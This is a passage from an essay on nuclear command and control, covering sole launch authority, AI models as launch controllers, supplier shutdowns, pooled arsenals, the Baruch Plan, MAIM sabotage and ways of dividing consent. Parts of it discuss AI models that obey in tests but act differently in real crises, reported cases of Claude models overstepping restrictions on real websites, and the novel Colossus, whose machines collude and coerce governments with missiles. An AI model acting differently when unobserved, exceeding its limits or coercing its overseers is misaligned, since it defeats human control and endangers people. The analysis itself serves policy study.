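An insider could also exploit the inability of Blair's crews to tell an order that the president had approved from one that somebody else had sent with genuine codes. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, notes that crews do not have all the codes they need to launch their own missiles, so a rogue crew would need help from above. A rogue officer at a command post with the codes would need only the crews' obedience.

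Lindsay compares the mad general in *Dr. Strangelove*, who tricks loyal airmen into attacking the Soviet Union, to a hacker. He stresses how hard it is to break into a real command system remotely and control it unnoticed. However, Borja cites a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. It found that testers using relatively simple tools had taken control of some new weapon systems and gone largely undetected. The auditors confirmed that their study included nuclear weapon systems but did not name them or describe their faults. Unal and Lewis (2018), in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, add that an intruder may get in through a supplier's components, and that the state may not know whether anyone has done so.

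Blocking a launch should be easier for an intruder than causing one, because the intruder only has to break a link that every order passes through. To cause a launch, it has to produce valid codes and usually deceive two people at each critical step.

But a hacker would find it hard to use this power for blackmail. Lindsay points out that a threat reveals the intrusion, and the victim can then repair the system. The hacker therefore has to keep the flaw secret to exploit or sell it. An official controller can make the threat openly, since its owner already knows about the veto and can't remove it without building another route for launch orders.

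### Sole control as a form of despotism

Some political theorists object to sole control even if nobody seizes it and everyone obeys. Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, makes this objection in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). According to the Kirkus review, the book argues that the United States has become a monarchy because a president who can order the deaths of millions at will has more power than any absolute ruler of the past.

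Scarry argues from both social contract theory and the US Constitution, according to *Bomb Control* in Issues in Science and Technology. In social contract theory, a government's authority depends on the consent of the people it governs. Scarry holds that people set up governments partly to restrain violence, and that a weapon one person can use without consulting them removes that restraint. Her constitutional argument rests on Congress's power to declare war. She wants to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, and told Harvard Magazine in *Nuclear Weapons Are Incompatible With the U.S. Constitution and Democracy* that they are "utterly incompatible with governance".

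The international relations scholar Daniel Deudney drew a similar conclusion from the history of republican thought in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that people need protection both from war between states and from an unchecked ruler at home, and that republics provide it by dividing power so that those who hold it can restrain each other. Nuclear weapons undermine this because one person can use them before anyone else has time to object. Deudney saw this as a form of despotism within otherwise free states, and wanted states to limit it through mutual arms control.

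The main practical objection to dividing launch authority is that it may make a response too slow to deter an attack. Blair, who wanted more checks on the president, acknowledged that a launch procedure designed to finish before enemy missiles land leaves no time for such checks. Congress cannot debate in six minutes, and an enemy who knew that a launch order required a vote could attack before the vote took place.

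This reply is strongest for launch on warning and weaker for a state that can safely wait. If the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, the power Kirkus Reviews emphasises, no enemy warheads are on their way and there is usually time to consult.

Divided authority can still weaken deterrence, because the United States also threatens to use nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. Suppose an invader would gain 50 by conquering an ally but lose 100 if the United States responded with nuclear weapons. It attacks unless the chance of that response is above 50/150, or one in three. A president who seems 40 percent likely to respond would deter it. If Congress also had to agree, and would do so half the time, the chance would fall to 20 percent and the invader would attack. Deterrence fails in this example even if Congress votes instantly, because Congress might refuse. The United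 States would have to weigh the weaker deterrence against the wars that Congress might prevent by refusing.

*The arsenal and the ballot box*, a study of whether nuclear weapons are compatible with democracy, takes a position between Scarry's and her critics'. It finds that a state could avoid excessive concentration of power and secrecy by changing its ideas about what deterrence requires, but could not avoid the speed and destructiveness of nuclear war. Reform would therefore make nuclear policy more democratic, but not fully democratic.

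Business Standard's *Absolute power*, a critical review of Scarry's book, calls her argument "legally interesting but highly abstract". The word "monarchy" may also exaggerate how much the president decides. Blair worried about a "steamrolled" president, and The Moscow Times quotes the Russian arms control expert Alexei Arbatov expressing a similar concern. He compared a president with only minutes to act to "a well-trained monkey that responds to a signal and pulls a lever".

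### Obedience in tests and in a real crisis

A state that made a machine its controller would want to test beforehand whether it would obey, but a test may not show what the machine would do in a real launch. The same is true of human crews. A typical missile officer of Blair's time practised launching hundreds of times, and he and his colleagues signed statements that they were willing to fire, but none of them ever had to. People differ, and if one crew refuses, another launch centre can usually fire its missiles, whereas copies of one AI model might all refuse together.

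Suppose the machine obeys in each of 1,000 tests. If a real crisis were just like another test, its engineers could be 95 percent confident that the chance of disobedience was below about 0.3 percent. But suppose they also think there is a 5 percent chance that the machine obeys in anything resembling a test and disobeys in a real war. Such a machine would pass every test, as would a perfectly obedient one, so the chance stays at 5 percent however many tests the engineers run.

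A machine like this could disobey without plotting against anyone. It may have learned from data from orderly exercises, whereas a real attack would bring broken communication links, contradictory orders and perhaps the death of the president. It may also behave differently when it judges that its actions have real consequences.

More realistic tests would help, but if the test data reach the live warning system, officers may mistake the test for a war, as they briefly did in November 1979. If engineers isolate the machine to prevent that, the isolation may reveal the test. After a real nuclear war, there might be nobody left to correct the machine.

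Current models sometimes exceed their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models overstepped restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. In an earlier assessment of more serious incidents, Anthropic found that one model took harmful actions even when it had clearer signs that its setting was real. These cases are a reason not to assume that a model will follow its instructions, though none involved nuclear weapons or a model bargaining with its owner.

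A 5 percent chance that the machine would refuse to retaliate hardly weakens deterrence, since retaliation would still be very likely, but a 5 percent chance that it would launch against orders in a crisis would be intolerable. Engineers therefore need much stronger evidence that the machine won't launch against orders than that it will retaliate when ordered.

### A supplier that can switch the service off

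A machine's supplier may also have power over its owner. In 1992 Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain the warheads on Ukrainian territory, while Russia depended on a Ukrainian factory to maintain some of its missiles. A Ukrainian missile designer suggested using one dependence to offset the other. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers has more immediate leverage because it can end the service at once.

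Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 show how a customer can lose access. Fortune (2026) reported that the company refused to give the Pentagon full access to its models because the proposed terms would have allowed the Pentagon to use them for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limited how military agencies and defence contractors could use its products.

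In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the company could not check users' nationalities as they connected, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had also withdrawn one of the models from a global telecoms company. The White House had objected to that customer's ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

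None of these cases concerned nuclear command. But if an ally's launch system had depended on one of the two models, a US export order could have blocked that ally's retaliation. A state could reduce the risk by running a copy of a model on its own computers. It would still need someone to maintain the software and have to trust that the supplier had not left a hidden way to disable the model.

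## One controller over every state's weapons

A supplier that could switch off one ally's launch system could switch off several if they all ran the same model, so control over nuclear weapons can become concentrated across states as well as within one. With separate arsenals, as now, each nuclear state can launch or withhold only its own weapons. With a master switch, every state keeps its weapons, but one state's system can also disable everyone else's, perhaps through a hidden flaw in their command software. With a pooled arsenal, one system holds all the weapons and no state has any of its own.

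### Who could strike without a reply

| | Separate arsenals | Master switch | Pooled arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can strike without a nuclear reply | Nobody, if the victim has a second-strike capability | The owner of the switch, against anyone | The controller, against anyone |
| Who can block a launch | Each state, but only its own | The owner of the switch, everyone's | The controller, everyone's |
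| What one fault can do | Start a war between two states, or leave one of them unable to retaliate | Disarm all the other states, or leave the switch dead when its owner relies on it | Fire or disable every weapon |

The owner of a master switch could also decide other states' conflicts by disabling one side's weapons and leaving the other's alone. But the switch might fail. With the payoffs used earlier, where an unanswered attack gains 10 and one that meets retaliation loses 100, attacking is worthwhile only if the switch is more than about 91 percent likely to work. An owner who put the chance at 95 percent when it was 70 percent would attack and lose 23 on average.

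Anyone able to control every state's nuclear weapons would have something close to a nuclear monopoly. The United States had an actual monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it could not dictate to the Soviet Union, which still imposed communist governments on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning western Europe.

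Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, counted about eight later wars in which one side had nuclear weapons, including the Korean, Vietnam and Falklands wars. No state used them in any of these wars, and he thought a taboo against using them had apparently been powerful. This is good evidence that a state may hold back even when its opponent has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It is weaker evidence about how a state with a worldwide monopoly would act, because several of those opponents had a nuclear-armed ally and most of the wars did not threaten the nuclear state's survival.

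### Why a balance needs two retaliators

A balance of power exists when no one is strong enough to dictate to everybody else. One state can deter another with nuclear weapons only if it can retaliate without the other's permission. If a single controller can block every launch in the world, nobody can threaten that controller with a nuclear strike. A balance therefore requires at least two parties that can retaliate independently, so that each has something to lose by attacking the other.

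Two states able to retaliate are a thin minimum. If each has a 5 percent chance of having lost that ability without knowing it, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of escaping retaliation. If a third state were sure to retaliate on the victim's behalf, and had the same chance of failing, the attacker's chance of escape would fall to 0.25 percent. But that state would be risking its own cities for someone else's, so an attacker might doubt that it would act. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Two states that bought the same flawed command software might fail together, which would make them no more reliable than one state, or leave neither able to retaliate.

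With a pooled arsenal, states may stop deterring one another because they no longer need to. France would not have to fear a Russian nuclear attack if neither country had nuclear weapons. Its safety would depend on the controller's choices, and it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons if the controller turned against it. States would still have other leverage, because they would pay the controller's staff or supply its electricity, and could send soldiers to its bases. This leverage would work better before a confrontation than during one, when the controller could threaten a city each time a state tried to use it.

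Pooling has a safety advantage. If each of nine states launched by mistake once every 4,000 years on average, there would be a mistaken launch somewhere about every 444 years. A single controller with the same error rate would make one every 4,000 years. A small mistake might also stay small, because no rival would be waiting to respond. But a large mistake could involve every warhead on Earth, and no one could stop a controller that deliberately misused the weapons.

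### The Baruch Plan

American officials considered something like a pooled arsenal before any other country had a bomb. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the wartime research, advised that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted an international agreement to prevent secret research and surprise attacks. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for international control, from the physicist Niels Bohr's in July 1944 to two rival plans in June 1946.

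The most ambitious plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their March 1946 report proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most important atomic activity. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, explains that the authority would own the facilities, materials and processes needed for bombs rather than rely mainly on inspecting those owned by others. The committee also wanted the authority to do advanced research. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its account of the report that an agency that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats.

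Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to present the American proposal, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He did not trust deterrence, telling the delegates that "Terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The original report had relied on openness and cooperation, but Baruch wanted violators punished. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister, relays Baruch's list of offences, including illegally possessing a bomb and seizing a plant that belonged to the authority.

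Under the UN Charter, any one of the five great powers could veto punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that in return the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages and after the other nations had signed.

A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946). Both plans would have ended with no national bombs, but each would have left the country proposing it safer during the transition. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and laboratories to inspection while the United States was still armed, whereas the United States would have given up its atomic monopoly under Gromyko's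 before it could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

The UN commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, Kihss (1946) expected Gromyko to oppose it in the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied, and the plan never took effect.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have saved the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the explanations. One group of researchers concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the emerging Cold War, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic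 Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable. If they had already decided to get a bomb, a fairer timetable would probably have changed little.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful. Hatz reports the argument that it became possible only because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Neither superpower had to disarm first and hope the other would follow, but a pooled arsenal would require some state to take that risk unless all the states could hand over their weapons in small, matched steps.

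### A force stronger than any state

The idea returned in the early 1960s in plans for general disarmament. The United States proposed that an international peace force should grow as national forces shrank, until no state could challenge it. Lincoln Bloomfield, in his *Foreword* (1963) to a journal issue on the subject, called this limited world government in all but name. He suspected that its sponsors had not fully grasped what they were proposing. They had not settled questions such as who would command the force and where it would be based, which would affect how easily one country might seize it.

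In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), written for the same issue, Schelling warned against expecting an ideal strategy for such a force, since it was hard enough to find one for the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union. He deliberately left open the chain of command, which no one had yet decided. A distrustful political authority might appoint several generals to command on alternate days, as the Roman senate did during Hannibal's invasion.

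A later article, *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), took up two of his points. Unless the force was merely ceremonial, it would need a strategy, and deciding that strategy would become a central concern of world politics. Governments would then compete over the controller's orders and appointments instead of missiles.

Some planners wanted to base the force on easily defended islands, such as Malta, Iceland and Trinidad. Schelling proposed stationing it inside the large industrial countries, which the article described as far more practical. Troops in a large country are close to the state they may need to restrain, but that state can surround them. An island is harder for a government to seize quietly, but a few hidden bombs might destroy everything on it.

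Louis Sohn, a lawyer and one of the main advocates of a world force, feared that its commander might become a Caesar. He proposed putting it under a committee of five or seven people, preferably from small nations. The article objected that he had offered no evidence from experience that command by committee would work. That objection is fair, but it applies to the whole idea of a world force, because nobody has ever run a force that could defeat every state.

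The force would also have to worry about cheating. Schelling pointed out in 2009 that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. In a world with no nuclear weapons, he expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding them at short notice. In a crisis, he thought, they would race to rebuild, and whoever got the first few weapons would coerce the others or attack their laboratories. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that governments would have disarmed only if they had concluded that a few nuclear weapons are not much use for defeating armies. It argued that they would also have arranged a quick conventional response to any violation, so a rival's preparations would frighten them less than Schelling supposed.

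A pooled arsenal would discourage cheating more strongly than either version of a disarmed world, because the controller could respond to a hidden bomb with thousands of its own. But only a state with a few hidden bombs could deter the controller. Every government would therefore have a defensible reason to keep some, and the controller would have a reason to search every country for them.

### Bostrom's singleton

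In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general idea a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine.

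The controller of a pooled arsenal would not automatically be a singleton. It could forbid nuclear war without being able to collect taxes or police streets, though it might use its weapons to acquire those powers. A singleton also need not be a single point of control. In a world republic, a launch might require the agreement of several officials.

Bostrom's argument for a single controller is that some problems may be impossible to solve while there are many independent powers with no authority above them. His main example is arms races. Each state arms because the others might, all of them pay for it, and they may end up destroying one another. One agency above them could stop the race. States can also agree to limits without such an agency, but any of them can withdraw.

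Bostrom's main objection to singletons was that "all the eggs are in one basket". A badly governed state may lose ground to better-governed competitors. Its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to other countries that do better. None of these checks would exist under a bad singleton, and Bostrom thought that one with good enough surveillance might last forever. He still considered it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form a singleton. He also warned that trying to create one by force, while opponents still had significant power, could be harmful and dangerous.

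### Colossus as a test case

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a pooled arsenal comes about without anyone planning it. The United States gives a computer irrevocable control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain. The Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian. The two computers demand a link and begin to work together. When the governments cut the link, the machines use missiles to force them to restore it. War between the states ends, as the builders had hoped, but the linked machines then govern both states.

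The two sides keep all their weapons but lose their independence, so the story begins with two retaliators and ends with one. Counting arsenals can therefore overstate the number of powers able to deter one another.

Four premises carry the plot, and they are not equally strong:

- *Both governments give up the power to refuse a launch.* This is a political choice, and no state is publicly known to have made it. Even the Soviet leaders who had Perimeter did not go that far.
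- *Machines built to oppose each other combine.* Nothing about being a machine makes this likely. Payne's language models showed no solidarity with one another, although he had cast them as rivals, so his games don't rule out collusion. A machine that hacked its opponent would reach the same end without any agreement.
- *The machine's threats are believable.* Retaliation against its own country would deter a human blackmailer. A computer under a mountain might have less to lose, depending on what it was trying to achieve.
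- *People can't disarm it.* In the novel, technicians secretly try to disable the warheads during maintenance, and the machine catches them. A real machine would need its technicians. Many modern warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so someone has to keep replacing it.

The machine could threaten the technicians as well, but it would need their skilled cooperation for years, and each city it destroyed would leave fewer people to maintain it. A machine with its own factories and robots would not have this weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country. Soldiers could not storm the mountain under those conditions either.

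### When a shrinking share makes war attractive

States that expect to lose their independence to a pooled arsenal or a master switch might go to war before it is in place. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), treats preventive war as a problem of unenforceable promises.

Suppose two states share disputed goods worth 100. One has 50 now, but it expects its rival's growing power to cut its share to 5. A war today would leave it 30, leave the rival 40 and destroy the rest. Both would do better under a deal that gave the declining state 35 permanently and the rising one 65. But once the rival is strong it can take 95, and nothing forces it to keep the deal. The declining state may therefore fight now, even if the rival has done nothing hostile.

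The government would give up something by fighting, because peace would let it keep 50 until the shift. If w is the weight it puts on the period after the shift, peace is worth 50(1 − w) + 5w. This is less than 30 when w is above about 0.44. For a government that expects the shift next year and cares about the next few decades, w would be well above that.

The risk of nuclear retaliation makes attacking less attractive. Suppose retaliation has probability q and would leave the attacker at −100. With nearly all the weight on the future, waiting is worth 5 and attacking is worth 30(1 − q) − 100q, so attacking is worse if q is above 19 percent. If a nuclear war counts as −1,000, which may be closer to how leaders see it, the threshold falls to 2.4 percent.

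By contrast, a sabotage operation might have a 40 percent chance of stopping the rival's advance, which would let the declining state keep its 50, and a 2 percent chance of setting off a nuclear war.

| Choice | Expected result, if nuclear war costs 100 |
|---|---|
| Wait | 5 |
| Attack a rival that cannot retaliate | 30 |
| Attack a rival that is 90 percent likely to retaliate | −87 |
| Sabotage | About 20.5 |

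With these numbers, sabotage is better than waiting as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war is just under 15 percent or lower. Threatening sabotage is even more attractive, because the threatening state loses little if the rival gives way. But if nuclear war is valued at −1,000, even a 2 percent chance of it reduces the value of sabotage to about 2.5, which is less than the value of waiting.

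A secure arsenal also protects the declining state's share, because even a richer rival can't safely seize what that state would use nuclear weapons to defend. This protection fails if the rival's new technology threatens the arsenal, for instance by finding hidden forces. The declining state might then fear conquest and put waiting at −100, the same as nuclear war, which would make the attack worth −87 look better than waiting. The danger is greatest when a government still has its deterrent but is convinced that it will soon lose it.

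Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider whether AI could produce such a moment between the United States and China. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very fast.

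AI also makes the shift in power hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles, but tests of what an AI system can do are often imprecise, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about the same project. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon argues even a superintelligence would find it difficult to overcome countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If leaders believed him, they would have much less reason to panic.

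### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state tempted to build an AI able to dominate the others would expect them to disable the project, and would therefore hold back. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the scheme, rivals could use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, and as a last resort missiles against the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that threatening such attacks is cheaper and more likely to succeed than racing.

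The proposal is attractive under the earlier calculation because a declining state that can credibly threaten sabotage does not need to consider war, and a leading state that expects sabotage gains less from rushing ahead. If the proposal worked, no one would gain control over every state's weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI down for a while. Big data centres are visible targets, but AI also advances through better algorithms and chips, which are not in one place. In time, a state might be able to surpass today's most advanced AI without a huge data centre.

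Improving defences could make the scheme more dangerous. Cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars that involved leading cyber powers, and future AI projects may use thousands of AI agents to find and fix security flaws. If better defences cut the saboteur's chance of success in the example from 40 to 5 percent, sabotage would be worth about 5.1, practically the same as waiting. The remaining threat would be missiles. A state might wrongly believe that a data centre housed a hidden project and fire missiles at it, and the data centre's owner might have nuclear weapons.

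MAIM also depends on shared beliefs. Nuclear deterrence works on leaders who have seen what a bomb does. MAIM can deter a government only if it believes that its rivals regard a certain level of AI as intolerable and knows roughly where that level is. A government that thinks of its project as ordinary industrial policy may pass that level without noticing. Rivals will also have to keep revising the level as AI improves, and each revision could be misunderstood.

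Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. They see deterrence as a possible way to buy time, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was imminent. They prefer international cooperation with verification and penalties for breaking the rules.

### Guarantees that a rival could check

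In Fearon's model, the two states fight because the rising one can't bind itself to a bargain that both prefer to war. Aarne and Petrie look for ways to bind it, and propose fitting AI chips with a second processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip is being used or refuse to run forbidden work. They describe two kinds of promise that such chips might support.

A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead in AI. States could limit the computing power used for each model, cap their total number of AI chips, share access to the best models or develop them in one joint project. The limits on computing power per model are the easiest to check, but algorithms would keep improving, and a state with more chips could use its existing AI to improve them faster. Another option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc's chips need a regularly renewed licence from the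 other bloc. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use the veto often. They think it would give the weaker side leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share, much as MAIM is supposed to, with less risk of explosions.

A sovereignty guarantee, as Aarne and Petrie call it, would be less demanding. The leading state could pull ahead in wealth and technology, but it would promise not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The 1972 limits on missile defence are a precedent. The promise would be harder to verify for technology that nobody has thought of yet. To be sure that a rival was not working on a new way to find submarines, inspectors might have to monitor its whole research system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could become closer to feasible if AI on guaranteed chips eventually did most of the research, though they admit that it would still be intrusive.

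Leading and lagging states would want different promises. A leading state would much prefer to protect its rivals' deterrents while keeping its lead. A lagging state might accept this and then be too weak to insist on anything once the unforeseen weapon is in sight. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press early for a balance-of-power guarantee, while they still have something to bargain with. Baruch faced the same timing problem.

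Both guarantees depend on chips that rivals trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs might each design one of a device's two processors, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed. They would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. For a single compromised chip, the chance would be 0.1 percent, and they warn that one might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

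A flaw in the licensing mechanism could also let one bloc shut down the other's chips in ways the other had never agreed to. The damage would be mostly economic if those chips ran only commercial data centres, but if they also ran warning systems or handled launch orders, one bloc could use a mechanism meant to preserve the balance of power to stop the other from detecting an attack or ordering a launch.

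## Dividing control and keeping people in charge

A state can divide control over its own nuclear weapons without trusted chips or a rival's agreement. Nuclear states already do this with several safeguards, most of which apply below the level of the national leader. Each safeguard makes one kind of failure less likely but usually makes another more likely.

### Keys, codes and votes

A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a critical step alone, so one disturbed or bribed officer cannot fire a missile. The second officer may also catch a mistake. Blair warned that a crew entering one wrong digit could select a different war plan and destroy Moscow instead of a missile site in Siberia. The drawback is that either officer can stop their crew from launching. The rule also does not protect against a false order that looks genuine, because both officers check the same message against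 the same codes.

Permissive action links are coded locks that guard against people who have a weapon but no authority to use it, such as thieves, mutinous troops or the soldiers of an ally that hosts it. The locks work even if everyone on the base is disloyal. But the code has to reach the weapon, so an enemy who destroys every post that holds the codes also disables the weapons that survived the attack. Giving the codes to more posts reduces this danger but increases the number of insiders who could unlock the weapons without permission. The United States accepted that risk when it spread the codes among its military command posts.

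Minuteman missiles have a further safeguard against a rogue crew. Five underground launch centres, each with a crew of two, control a squadron of 50 missiles. As former crews usually describe the system, a launch command from one centre counts as one vote, and the missiles fire promptly only if a second centre sends one too. A single vote starts a timer. Any of the other centres can send a command to block the launch before the timer runs out, but if none does, the missiles fire.

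The timer lets a lone surviving centre retaliate after an attack has destroyed the other four. It also means the other crews can veto a launch only while they are alive and connected. If a fault cut them off, two rogue officers who had obtained the unlock codes could launch without a second vote. Removing the timer would end this danger, but an attacker could then prevent the launch of all 50 missiles by destroying four launch centres, unless a command aircraft could take over.

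Submarines can stay on patrol for months, but Blair expected the network that sends their orders to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. Britain keeps the codes and a letter from the prime minister on board, so that destroying London would not prevent retaliation. A captain might wrongly conclude that London has been destroyed, but a hidden submarine has little reason to hurry. A government can tell its captains to wait for days and try every channel before they open the letter. An ordinary radio failure would probably have ended by then.

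Extra communication routes help only if they would work during a nuclear war. In the Cold War, Strategic Air Command kept a command post, code-named Looking Glass, in the air around the clock with a general on board. Blair, who was a support officer for it for a time, recalled that its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam as it unwound. Scientists then found that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. For years, this important back-up was much weaker than it appeared, though the military has since better protected the electronics of its command aircraft.

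With more routes, a mistaken order could also start in more places. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Crews rely on authentication codes to catch such errors, but every additional post that can send a valid order needs access to those codes.

### A second signature before first use

None of these safeguards requires a US president to get anyone's consent before using nuclear weapons first. Blair wanted the United States to renounce first use. In case it did not, he proposed requiring the consent of other officials, and he compared his plan with several others.

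| Proposal | Who must act besides the president | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary confirms that the order is the president's, and the attorney general certifies that it is legal | First use |
| Blair | Senior members of Congress approve, then the defence secretary and attorney general agree | First use |
| Markey–Lieu bill | Congress approves | First use |
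| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The next two people in line for the presidency agree, normally the vice-president and the Speaker of the House | Any use |

The Betts and Waxman version would stop an impostor or a plainly illegal order, but not a lawful order that was reckless. It also relies on two people the president appoints. A president could dismiss a defence secretary who refused and ask the deputy instead. The president cannot dismiss the vice-president or the Speaker, so the fourth proposal provides a more independent check, although the vice-president will usually be a political ally.

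The members of Congress in Blair's plan would also be independent of the president. He wanted the leaders of both chambers and of the main defence and intelligence committees to review and vote on a proposed first use. In an emergency, the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore could act for the whole group. The launch procedure would add them to the emergency conference automatically.

Congress might not be able to impose such a rule by law. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, told Blair that there are strong arguments that Congress has the power to restrict first use, but that the Justice Department would probably disagree. American courts do not settle such disputes. A president could also sign the bill while reserving a right to disregard it.

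Changing the path of a launch order might work better than a law alone. At present the Pentagon war room sends the order straight to the crews. Blair wanted a first-use order to go first to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, who could stop an illegitimate order before it reached the crews. They might give way under pressure, but the president would at least have to persuade them.

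All these plans would also make the American promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons less believable. A government that adopted one would have to judge whether conventional forces could make up for the lost deterrence.

### A different rule for retaliation

Consent is easiest to obtain before first use, when the officials are alive, the telephones work and there is usually time to talk. A surprise attack removes all three advantages. Suppose each of three officials has a 60 percent chance of surviving and being reachable. If all three must agree, they can order retaliation only 22 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if any one of them may order it alone.

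The main danger with first use is a reckless order. If two other officials would each independently refuse such an order 80 percent of the time, requiring both to consent would let only 4 percent of reckless orders through. A state could therefore require shared consent for first use and let authority pass to the survivors once an enemy has struck.

American predelegation in the Cold War had a condition of this kind. According to Blair, commanders had to have both lost contact with Washington and received confirmation of nuclear strikes by an identified enemy. But they then had almost complete freedom. A later deputy commander of Strategic Air Command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out attack. A safer version would let survivors order only a plan the president had already approved, and would require at least two of them to agree.

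Blair wanted a command system that could last as long as the submarines, so that launch authority would not have to be dispersed again. It would have many small satellites, and command posts on land and at sea instead of short-lived aircraft. The president or a legal successor could then take days to decide. Blair thought the system might raise annual spending on nuclear command from $4 billion to $8 billion or more.

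Blair's solution is better for a state that can afford it, partly because it leaves time for a second opinion about how to retaliate. A general who stood next to President Carter during an exercise told Blair that Carter reacted angrily to a simulated limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack. In a real war, that order would almost certainly have brought an all-out attack in return. Dispersed authority makes more sense for states whose leaders and communications would probably not survive an attack.

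Launch on warning is the hardest case for a system that requires other officials' consent for first use but not for retaliation. The president would believe that the launch was retaliation, but if the warning was false, it would be first use. If a warning is enough to waive the consent requirement, the check disappears during false alarms, when it could be most valuable. If only a confirmed explosion waives it, the president has to reach the other officials within minutes or wait for the warheads to land.

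Gronlund and her colleagues would require other officials' consent even after a warning, and would return to sole authority only if the war room could not reach those officials. Blair was unsure that a co-signer would help much, because that person would have the same few minutes and incomplete information. He preferred to give up launch on warning. Doing so would also make the two rules easier to apply, since an explosion is much harder to misread than a radar track, though investigators might still need time to establish who caused it.

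### What states have promised about human control

Governments have been more willing to promise that a person will decide than to say how many people must agree. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from July 2026, defines the usual terms. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a person to select and authorise specific targets. A weapon with a human on the loop can act on its own, and the person can only step in to stop it. A fully automated system has no person in either role.

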